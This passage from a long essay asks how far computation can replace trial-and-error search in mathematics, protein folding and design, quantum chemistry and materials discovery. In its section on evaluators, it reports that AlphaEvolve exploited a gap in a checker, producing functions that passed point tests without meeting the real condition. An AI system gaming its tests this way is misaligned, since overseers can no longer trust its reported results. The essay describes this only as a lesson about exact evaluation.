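Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved several, and fell short on some. On one problem, about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, it beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

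AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets show how much a hint can help. A set in a plane of q² points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, that is roughly a hundred thousand points instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then told it that the larger number was possible, without explaining how. It quickly came within a constant factor of that number and later matched it. Tao's worry about rumours in mathematics concerns the same kind of information.

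In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces. Tao simplified the idea by hand and found a construction that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They also found that users with expertise in a problem always got much better results from it than other users.

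Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. That work is part of the total effort of the search.

### Blind variation and guided proposals

In a classic 1960 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from trial and error, or what he called blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that whoever produces the variations cannot know in advance which will succeed. He accepted that people use shortcuts, but held that each shortcut contains knowledge gained from earlier trials, and that using it still involves some trial and error.

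AlphaEvolve fits this description closely. It varies programs and keeps the best, and its language model learned from code that people had already written and tested. But Campbell's claim doesn't specify how many trials a discovery needs. FunSearch tested only millions of programs, whereas a search through every subset would have needed 10^1,975 trials.

Random mutation under the same evaluator is a fairer comparison than exhaustive search, which nobody would use to find cap sets. Suppose a program needs a different ten-character expression in one place. With 100 possible characters there are 10^20 replacements, and nearly all would stop the program from running. A language model usually writes working code, and its changes resemble ones that programmers have found useful. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that searching among programs in this way often needs thousands or even millions of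 times fewer candidates than altering the objects directly.

Each call to a language model also takes far more computation than a random change, so brute force can still work better when candidates are quick to score. For this reason, Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write search programs, each of which could test millions of candidates on its own. The model guided the choice of search method, but the search still involved a great deal of trial and error.

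On small problems, the advantage of guidance can disappear. In *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy*, Xia and Wang (2026) report a test on 158 problems that require finding the formula behind a set of data. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas at random, did best on 79, a combination of genetic programming and a language model on 76, and the language model alone on three. The combination did rescue 25 of the 46 cases in which genetic programming had failed badly. Random changes have a reasonable chance of improving a short formula, but probably a much smaller chance of improving a program with hundreds of lines.

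### Deceptive objectives

Keeping whatever scores best can also steer a search away from its goal. An objective is deceptive if the way to the goal first passes through worse scores. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in 2011 with simulated robots in mazes. One version of their evolutionary program kept the robots that finished nearest to the goal. The other kept the robots that finished far from where earlier robots had, regardless of their distance from the goal.

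The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal. Rewarding progress solved it in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots crowded into the dead ends, while rewarding novelty solved it in 39. Under the novelty reward, going to a dead end earned nothing once enough robots had reached it, so the search moved to other parts of the maze.

Novelty search worked because a robot in a closed maze can finish in only a limited number of places. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search rarely succeeded either. Most scientific problems are more like the open maze, where a search can keep reaching new places without finding the goal.

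AlphaEvolve compromises by keeping a varied collection of good programs in its database as well as the best one. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasional suggestions from a weaker model could help by adding variety. A better scoring rule can also make an objective less deceptive. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, counting the touching pairs gives no credit for near misses. The search went faster when the score depended on the distances between the cylinders.

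### When new hypotheses repeat old ones

In their June 2026 preprint, Xia and Wang claim that discovery saturates when new hypotheses stop providing independent information, even if a huge number remain untried. They measure this with an effective number of hypotheses, which is 100 for a hundred unrelated hypotheses and 1 for a hundred copies of one hypothesis. For a hundred formulas meant to predict Chinese share prices, it was about 29.

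In simulations with highly redundant hypotheses, recombining existing ones had a success rate of 15.5 per cent. Adding proposals of the kind a language model might make raised this to 20.3. When the hypotheses were almost independent, the extra proposals made hardly any difference. Another simulation tested whether novelty alone was enough:

| Source of new proposals | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 |
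| Random mixtures of neglected hypotheses | 8.03 |
| Neglected hypotheses chosen for their link to the target | 12.30 |
| The hidden answer itself | 15.00 |

The random proposals differed most from the existing hypotheses and were almost useless. But the better proposals came from a procedure that could measure each hypothesis against the target, so the test shows that direction matters but doesn't show that a language model can supply it.

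The claim about saturation is partly true by definition, since a hypothesis that adds no information cannot be much of a discovery. The prediction that outside ideas help most where existing ones overlap is more useful. The simulations support it, but the share-price data support it less clearly. In those data, the gain was largest among the most similar formulas, but it was larger among the least similar than among a group in between. Xia and Wang call their principle a candidate law and leave a general test to future work.

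### Cheap and exact evaluators

AlphaEvolve could test thousands of wrong guesses because its evaluators were fast. A computer checks a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices by comparing 4,096 numbers. It checks a cap set of 512 points by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

Evaluators also have to be exact, because a search will exploit any gap in them. Georgiev and colleagues report that when an evaluator tested functions only at selected points to see whether they stayed positive, AlphaEvolve found functions that passed the test but did not stay positive.

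Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between problems with repeatable checks that take few resources and problems such as molecular design, where a researcher has the resources to test only a small fraction of the candidates.

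## Protein folding: a shortcut in nature and a shortcut learned from data

Proteins have far more possible forms than anyone could test. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds and are called residues once they are in the chain. Most chains fold into one shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find this shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 residues, each with three possible positions relative to its neighbour, has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi calculate in *Levinthal's paradox* (1992) that trying them all at 10^13 a second would take about 10^27 years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that Levinthal himself estimated 10^300 shapes for a typical protein. Yet proteins fold within seconds, and some within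 milliseconds.

According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, Levinthal thought that nearby residues quickly form stable local structures, which limit the options for the rest of the chain. He also thought that each protein folds along a definite pathway rather than searching at random.

### A small bias and a funnel

Zwanzig and colleagues used a simple model to show how little guidance a chain needs. Each link in the model is either correct or incorrect, and switches at random, independently of the others. A link has one correct position and two incorrect ones, and an incorrect position costs extra energy, U. The average time until all N links are correct is about

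t ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N × r), where K = 2e^(−U/kT).

Here r is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong, and kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. In their example, an incorrect link corrects itself about a billion times a second. The formula then gives these times:

| Energy cost of an incorrect link | Effective options per link (1 + K) | Time for 100 links | Time for 200 links |
|---|---|---|---|
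| None | 3 | 8 × 10^28 years | 2 × 10^76 years |
| 1 kT | 1.74 | 380,000 years | 2 × 10^29 years |
| 2 kT | 1.27 | about 1 second | about 375 years |
| 3 kT | 1.10 | about a microsecond | about 9 milliseconds |

An energy penalty of 2 kT is small for chemistry, but it removes nearly all of the search. This works because each link in the chain responds to its own energy, independently of the others. A thief would have the same advantage with the twenty-dial lock if each dial tended to stick at its correct number.

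The folding time still grows exponentially with the chain's length, as with any heuristic that only prunes options. The model also assumes that every link favours its correct position, which is much of what a theory of folding has to explain. Zwanzig and colleagues call the model highly simplified and did not expect it to be directly useful for explaining folding.

In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues give a more general answer. They picture every possible shape of the chain as a point on a landscape, with its energy as the height. Levinthal's calculation assumes that this landscape is flat except for a single hole, like a golf course. By the same reasoning, they note, crystals could never form. A protein's landscape is more like a funnel, where shapes that resemble the final one tend to have lower energy, so random movements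 carry the chain downhill from almost anywhere.

In *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, Dill and Chan (1997) go further and call the paradox little more than a misconception. They also reject Levinthal's single pathway, because a pathway leads from one starting shape to the final one, while an unfolded chain can start in almost any shape. They replace it with a funnel, in which different copies of the same protein can take different routes to the same final shape.

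In 1997, Alexei Finkelstein and Azat Badretdinov proposed a theory that explains why longer chains fold faster than Zwanzig's formula implies. They assumed that a folded region appears somewhere in the chain and grows. The main obstacle is the energy needed to form the boundary between the folded and unfolded parts. The area of this boundary grows as N^(2/3), so the folding time grows exponentially with N^(2/3) instead of N. When the folded and unfolded states are equally stable, the theory predicts that a chain of 100 residues takes between about 50 microseconds and just over a day to fold. *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews this approach and later work on predicting folding times.

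Many long proteins also consist of several domains, sections of the chain that can fold more or less separately. Their folding times roughly add instead of multiplying, as with the four doors.

### Hard in general, easy for natural proteins

The best fold can still be very hard to compute. In the HP model, a common simplification, every residue is either water-repelling (H) or water-attracting (P), and the chain lies on a square grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most contacts between H residues that are not neighbours in the chain. A chain of 100 residues can take about 3 × 10^42 paths across the grid. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP.

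The difficulty comes from conflicts between parts of the chain. Bringing two H residues together also moves the residues on either side of them, which may end up next to residues they don't suit. Bryngelson and colleagues call this frustration. A badly frustrated chain has many deep valleys in its landscape, with the chain folded into a very different shape at the bottom of each, and it can remain stuck in the wrong one.

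If natural molecules could quickly find the lowest-energy fold for every sequence, a laboratory could solve NP-complete problems by making suitable molecules and looking at their shapes. Bryngelson and colleagues think that no natural system can do this. They suggest two possible reasons proteins still fold. Either natural proteins settle into shapes other than their lowest-energy one, or evolution has selected sequences that reach their lowest-energy shape quickly. The NP-completeness proof doesn't determine which is right.

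Natural selection seems to explain most cases of fast, reliable folding. Bryngelson and colleagues report that in experiments on random and designed sequences, most folded into several different shapes and only a small fraction folded reliably. A chain that folds slowly or into varying shapes is usually useless to a cell, and may harm it. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* points out that evolution strongly favours the best cases, rather than the worst cases that complexity theory describes.

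Some proteins do not fold into their most stable shape. In 1998, Julie Sohl, Sheila Jaswal and David Agard reported that the working shape of alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is less stable than its unfolded forms. By itself, the chain would take about 1,800 years to fold. Bacteria make the enzyme with an extra length of chain that speeds up folding more than a billionfold, and the folded enzyme then destroys the extra length.

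Nature's shortcut lies mainly in proteins' amino acid sequences. Evolution found these sequences by trial and error over billions of years, and each new copy of a protein folds without repeating that search.

### Folding proteins from physical laws

If the sequence determines the shape, a computer should be able to predict the shape from physics. The usual method, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms very slightly and repeats. Researchers approximate these forces with formulas fitted to experiments and quantum chemistry.

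D. E. Shaw Research in New York built a supercomputer called Anton to simulate proteins. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) describes its simulations of 12 small proteins, with 10 to 80 residues each. Eleven folded to the shapes known from experiments. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the researchers replaced it with a related protein, which did fold. In eight of the 12 cases, the typical simulated shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one on average. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

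The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds of molecular time in total and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. They took trillions of steps, each covering only a few quadrillionths of a second. The number of steps is far smaller than the 3^80 shapes that Levinthal's reasoning gives for the largest protein, so the simulated chains did not find their folds by trying every shape.

The results also partly support Levinthal's idea of pathways. The parts of a protein that tended to form briefly in the unfolded chain usually formed first when it folded. For nine of the 11 proteins analysed, the different paths shared more than 60 per cent of their correct contacts at any given stage, and Lindorff-Larsen and his colleagues treat them as variations on one route. Larger proteins may have more distinct routes.

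All 12 proteins were unusually fast folders. A protein that takes a second to fold would need over 100 times as much simulated time as all of these runs combined to fold once. Simulation is also difficult because the forces are hard to model accurately enough and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

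### AlphaFold 2: clues from related sequences

The approach that succeeded on most natural proteins uses clues left by evolution. Suppose two residues are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may no longer fit together until another mutation makes the other smaller. Related species therefore tend to show matching changes at the two positions. According to *Starting at Go*, an article on how machine learning came to dominate this field, researchers turned to such statistical methods around 2010, when it was becoming clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy.

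Researchers line up hundreds of related sequences and look for pairs of positions that change together. The positions in each pair are probably close in space, although some pairs change together for other reasons. A few dozen reliable contacts can rule out nearly all of the 3^100 shapes. Researchers can then represent the problem as a map of which residues are near each other instead of as the angles along a chain.

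DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences as input and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. It repeatedly updates each entry using the entries that link the two residues to a third, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. A second part of the network turns the result into positions for all the atoms except hydrogen, and the whole network then runs again on its own output.

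Jumper and colleagues traced 192 intermediate structures through this process. For some proteins, the network had the right fold within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged parts of the structure for many layers before reaching a good one. So a little search remains, but predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes only about a minute on one graphics processor.

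DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have recently measured but not published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues close to their true positions. The organisers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of targets. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

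In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, call the result astonishing. According to DeepMind, AlphaFold's models allowed Lupas's institute to solve a structure it had been stuck on for nearly a decade.

The network does not imitate folding, and it predicts a protein's final shape much better than the steps that lead to it. However, it seems to have learned more than a list of known shapes. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures without any related sequences and found that its confidence scores identified the accurate ones very well. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, and that it uses related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. Jumper and colleagues had suggested a similar role for the related sequences, because accuracy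 falls sharply with fewer than about 30 of them but improves little beyond 100.

### How much depended on the data

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures, together with large databases of sequences. Training took a few weeks on 128 processor cores, but laboratories around the world had spent half a century measuring the structures. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that finding a single structure often took a year or more. Managers of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that holds the structures, estimate that replacing one would cost about $100,000 on average, or $17 billion for all 170,000. Lighthill's point about borrowed knowledge applies here on a very large scale. Even the cleverest researcher could not have trained AlphaFold 2 in 1969, because most of the measurements did not exist.

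The training data were available for years before anyone used them this well. The training structures for the published version of AlphaFold were all public by 30 April 2018. Every other team in the 2020 contest could download the same archive, and several used the large sequence database that DeepMind relied on. The gap between AlphaFold's median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms and the next best method's 2.8 therefore came mostly from better methods and more computing power.

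Researchers have since retrained an open-source copy of the network on much smaller sets of structures. It did surprisingly well with as few as 1,000 diverse structures, and the archive had that many structures in the early 1990s. A laboratory at that time still could not have built AlphaFold 2, because it lacked the computing power and most of the sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and water, the average contest score fell by 6.1 points. But the retraining results suggest that a better method could have worked with far fewer measured structures than the field had collected by 2018.

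I think this is good evidence that insight can reduce the number of experiments a field needs. It doesn't show that insight could have replaced them, because even the smallest training set consisted of measured structures.

### Complexes, motion and mutations

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and it has largely superseded AlphaFold 2 for predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. It relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 did, and it generates atom positions by starting with random ones and gradually removing the randomness.

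AlphaFold 3 is limited by its training data, which mostly show proteins as still images, although many proteins work by changing shape. For example, one group of proteins is open when alone and closed when holding another molecule, but the program predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicts neat structures for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

Predicting the effects of mutations is a related weakness. Changing one residue out of 300 hardly alters the set of related sequences, so the prediction may barely change even if the mutation stops the protein from folding. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters reported in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 predicted normal structures for mutated proteins that experiments had shown to be disrupted.

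Researchers studying how proteins move have returned to physical simulation. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, a network that generates many of the shapes a protein takes instead of just one. They trained it on predicted structures, measurements of protein stability, and over 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the Anton study. BioEmu can produce thousands of shapes an hour on a single graphics processor, but its results are only as reliable as the simulations and measurements used to train it.

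### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the inverse problem. The designer has to find a sequence for a protein that does a certain job. A chain of 100 residues has 20^100 possible sequences, about 10^130, far more than the number of shapes in Levinthal's example.

In one respect, though, design is easier than prediction. Prediction starts from a given sequence, but a designer can choose any sequence that works. Very different sequences can fold to nearly the same shape, so there are many right answers. The designer can also avoid sequences that are hard to fold or predict, as evolution did, so the worst cases of the folding problem matter much less.

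Even random amino-acid sequences sometimes produce functional proteins. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak screened about 6 × 10^12 random proteins, 80 residues long, for ones that bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one in 10^11 did. At that rate, finding one by testing sequences individually would be impractical, but such proteins are far more common than they would be if only one of the 20^80 possible sequences worked.

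Most recent work aims to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues at the University of Washington tested between 15,000 and 100,000 computer designs for each of 12 targets, and typically well under one per cent bound. A year later, Joseph Watson and colleagues introduced RFdiffusion, which generates new protein backbones by removing noise. Another network then chooses a sequence for each backbone, and AlphaFold 2 predicts whether that sequence will fold and bind as intended. Researchers test only the most promising designs in the laboratory.

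Three systems from 2025 need even fewer tests. BindCraft, by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, adjusting a protein's sequence until the network predicts with high confidence that it will bind. Chai-2, from the company Chai Discovery, designs antibodies, which are harder to design because they bind through flexible loops. BoltzGen, from a team led by MIT researchers, was tested on nine targets that were unlike any protein with a known structure bound to a binder.

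| System | Targets | Designs tested per target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | 12 | 15,000–100,000 | Typically well under 1% bound |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | 5 | 95 | 19% bound |
| BindCraft, 2025 | 12 | A few to a few dozen | 46% bound on average, from 10% to 100% by target |
| Chai-2, 2025 | 52 | Up to 20 | 16% bound, with at least one binder for half the targets |
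| BoltzGen, 2025 | 9 | Up to 15 of each type | Strong binders for two thirds of targets |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the targets and the definitions of success differ. Watson and colleagues counted a design as a success if it gave at least half the signal of a known binder at a fairly high concentration. BoltzGen's figure counts targets instead of designs and requires binding at concentrations thousands of times lower.

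Averages can also hide uneven results. If every Chai-2 design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs per target would produce at least one binder for 97 per cent of targets. The actual figure was 50 per cent, so the successes must have been concentrated on some targets, while nearly all the designs for others failed.

The developers of these systems chose their own targets and reported their own results. In an open competition in 2024, the company Adaptyv Bio tested 400 designs from many teams against EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, and 53 bound. EGFR is well studied, and entrants could start from known binders.

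Computation has therefore cut the number of laboratory tests needed to find a binder from tens of thousands to a few dozen or fewer, at least for favourable targets. To work as a drug, a protein must also avoid binding to other molecules, survive in the body and not provoke the immune system. None of the tests in the table measured all of these properties. Enzymes are harder to design than binders because they must hold several atoms in precise positions while a chemical reaction moves them.

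## Molecular machines and new materials: how far calculation replaces the laboratory

Enzymes are hard to design partly because a chemical reaction rearranges electrons. Erwin Schrödinger published an equation for the behaviour of electrons in 1926. In principle, it can be used to calculate the strength of steel, the colour of a dye and the outcome of almost any chemical reaction. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Kohn (1999) repeats a story that the physicist Paul Dirac declared soon afterwards that chemistry had come to an end, but added that the equation was almost always far too complex to solve.

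### The exponential wall

Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others. The wave function in Schrödinger's equation therefore assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so N electrons have 3N. If a program needs p numbers to describe the variation along one coordinate, it needs p^(3N) for the whole wave function.

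Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called this an exponential wall. Even with p = 3, the lowest value he considered, a computer that can handle a billion numbers can describe only six electrons. Describing 100 electrons, slightly fewer than a caffeine molecule has, would take 3^300 numbers, or about 10^143. Kohn rounded this to 10^150 and stressed that his estimates were rough. He thought clever methods might raise the limit from six electrons to about 20.

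The equation works very well for small molecules. Splitting a hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, takes 4.75 electronvolts. The first calculation, in 1927, gave 3.14. By 1933, a wave function with up to 13 adjustable numbers gave 4.70.

### Density functional theory

Kohn got around the wall with density functional theory (DFT), which he developed with Pierre Hohenberg in 1964 and Lu Sham in 1965. It replaces the wave function with the electron density, the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. According to Zangwill (2014) in *The education of Walter Kohn and the creation of density functional theory*, scientists before DFT thought that only the wave function could describe a system completely. Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the density of the lowest-energy state contains all the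 necessary information.

An argument usually credited to the chemist E. Bright Wilson makes this plausible. The electron density has a sharp peak at each atomic nucleus. The positions of the peaks show where the nuclei are, their steepness gives the charge of each nucleus, and the density summed over all space gives the number of electrons. These facts are enough to write down Schrödinger's equation for the molecule, so the density determines everything that follows from the equation.

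The lowest energy of a molecule is then

E = min over n of { ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + F[n] },

where n(r) is the density at point r and v(r) is the pull of the nuclei there. F is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into a single number. It gives the energy of the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and it is the same for every molecule. A solver can therefore search among functions of three coordinates instead of 3N. This is a change of representation, like colouring the chessboard, and it works for every molecule and material.

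But nobody knows a usable exact formula for F. Kohn and Sham reduced the unknown part to a relatively small remainder, the exchange-correlation energy, and researchers have been approximating it ever since. The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density.

There is probably no efficient exact formula for F. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that computing F to high accuracy is at least as hard as every problem in QMA. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly but probably cannot always find quickly. Their proof used magnetic fields that vary from place to place. O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Structure in a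 Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, proved a similar result without these fields, for electrons restricted to a fixed set of possible states.

So DFT does not remove the exponential difficulty, which in the hardest cases lies in computing F. Most chemistry seems far from those cases, and Schuch and Verstraete note that practical work usually needs much less accuracy than their theorem assumes. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) makes the general point that such worst-case results prove a boundary exists but don't show "the distance from the wall".

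### The cost of accuracy

With the usual approximations, the computing time for a DFT calculation grows roughly as N^3, where N is the size of the molecule. The standard method for very accurate work on small molecules is a form of coupled-cluster theory whose computing time grows as N^7, so doubling the molecule's size multiplies the time by 2^7, or 128.

| Growth of cost | Molecule twice as large | Molecule ten times as large | Gain from a computer 1,000 times as fast |
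|---|---|---|---|
| N^3 | 8 times the cost | 1,000 times | A molecule 10 times as large |
| N^7 | 128 times | 10 million times | A molecule 2.7 times as large |
| 3^(3N), Kohn's estimate for the wave function | The square of the cost | The tenth power of the cost | Two more electrons |

A calculation that takes an hour for a small molecule would take six weeks for a molecule ten times as large if its running time scales as N^3, and over 1,100 years if it scales as N^7. Only the N^3 calculation is practical, although both scale polynomially.

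Approximations that save computing time can be a problem because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. Chemists usually call an error of one kilocalorie per mole in this barrier "chemical accuracy". At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted speed about fivefold, while an error of five kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of about 4,600. Common forms of density functional theory (DFT) are often wrong by several kilocalories per mole.

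The band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, is also hard to calculate. It helps determine the colour of an LED. The simplest form of DFT often underestimates it by half or more. In a 2006 test, a method that needs much more computation was still about 8 per cent off for diamond and 11 per cent off for zinc oxide.

Chemists regularly use methods whose computing time grows as N^7 for molecules with a dozen or more atoms. In 2013, Frank Neese's group ran a calculation on a 644-atom protein using a version that skips most of the work on distant pairs of electrons. People debating online what a superintelligent AI could design sometimes overstate the difficulty of such calculations, for example by claiming that N^7 methods can handle nothing larger than helium.

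The exchange-correlation energy is a central part of DFT, and its exact form would include van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between atoms that aren't bonded to each other. The claim that DFT ignores exchange and correlation, and therefore cannot describe these forces, is wrong. The older approximations do miss them at long range, because they estimate the energy at each point from the electron density nearby. Standard corrections, such as one that Stefan Grimme's group published in 2010, now add them with almost no extra computation. These corrections are also approximations, but they are accurate enough for a great deal of chemistry.

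### Machine-learned chemistry

Machine learning has made calculations more accurate and faster. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes Skala, a Microsoft functional that learned the exchange-correlation energy from a large set of computationally demanding wave-function calculations. It reaches chemical accuracy for the energy needed to break small molecules into separate atoms. On a wider range of reactions, it is about as accurate as the best functionals designed by people, but needs only as much computation as a simpler kind of functional. These results are for main-group elements, so they don't cover the transition metals in many enzymes and industrial catalysts.

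A machine-learned force field predicts the forces on atoms without calculating how the electrons are distributed, and it can be about 10,000 times faster than density functional theory (DFT). In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publicly released over 100 million DFT calculations for training such models. The calculations covered systems of up to 350 atoms and took about six billion processor-hours. As in chess, much of the computation now goes into producing training data.

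These force fields are weakest in situations unlike their training data. In a 2025 paper, Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three general-purpose ones and found that all three underestimated the forces on atoms far from their usual resting positions. Most of the training data came from atoms close to those positions. A little extra data corrected much of the error, but someone must first know about the error. Reactions, surfaces and strained machine parts all involve atoms in unusual positions, so a designer of molecular machines would need accuracy where these models have been weakest. A force field trained on DFT also inherits the errors of DFT.

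### Predicted crystals and made ones

Calculation has sometimes predicted a new material's behaviour very well. In 2014, Defang Duan and colleagues calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, at two million times atmospheric pressure, would conduct electricity without resistance below about 191 to 204 kelvin. That was far warmer than for any superconductor of its type then known. The next year, Mikhail Eremets's group measured the threshold at 203 kelvin. This was a favourable case because the compound has only two elements and a simple crystal structure.

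The full space of possible crystals is much larger. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements from 80, and each choice allows many proportions and arrangements. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that swapped elements in known crystals and used a neural network to select the most promising candidates. It then tested these with DFT and retrained the network on the results. Over several rounds, the share that passed rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

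GNoME tested whether a crystal had less energy than any mixture of known crystals made from the same atoms. About 2.2 million new structures passed, and 381,000 still passed when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

A crystal that passes this test may still be impossible to make, or have no use. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who reviewed the list in 2024, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The calculations also assume absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal. In a hot furnace, similar elements often swap places at random, so two crystals that differ in the calculations may be the same disordered material when made.

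That problem was central to a dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and used software to identify the products from their X-ray patterns. In the same month as GNoME, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 supposedly new target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought the product was probably a known disordered version of the predicted compound. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software.

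The robot made powders quickly but couldn't reliably identify them. AlphaEvolve exploited a similar weakness in one of its evaluators. A programmer can fix that kind of test in minutes, whereas identifying a powder can require an expert and further measurements.

The best-known later result had the same problem. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals with requested properties. Its developers requested a particular stiffness, and a laboratory made one of the proposed compounds and measured a stiffness within 20 per cent of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was a disordered material reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The stiffness prediction was still reasonably good, but the claim to have designed something new is doubtful.

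Searches with a narrower goal have done better. In a 2024 project, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened about 32 million candidates for a battery's solid electrolyte. Machine-learned models predicted that half a million would be stable, and further calculations reduced these to 18. The team made and tested a promising family of compounds in which sodium replaces much of the lithium. Calculation had removed more than 99.999 per cent of the candidates, but the batteries still needed years of development.

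*From Alchemy to AIchemy* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one, and automated equipment carries it out. It lists new organic lasers among their discoveries. In the laser project, published in 2024, several laboratories shared the work and found 21 materials as good as or better than the best then known. This approach makes experiments quicker and better chosen, but doesn't replace them.

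In drug discovery, the size of the search space may matter little because candidates are slow to test. Estimates of the number of practical small molecules start at about 10^60, too many to list, but Aspuru-Guzik argues that generative models can still search among them. He and the company Insilico Medicine used one to find a promising inhibitor of the protein DDR1 within 45 days. But human trials usually take years, and only about one in ten drug candidates that enter them wins approval. Many fail because the chosen protein matters too little in the disease or because of side effects, and a better search for molecules cannot by itself rule out these problems. In 2025, an Insilico drug for a lung disease gave encouraging results in a trial of 71 patients, which is too few to establish that it works.

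### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, but Drexler's machines would bring them together with tiny arms and conveyors. The machines could eventually build copies of themselves. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he worked out much of the physics by calculation, without laboratory experiments.

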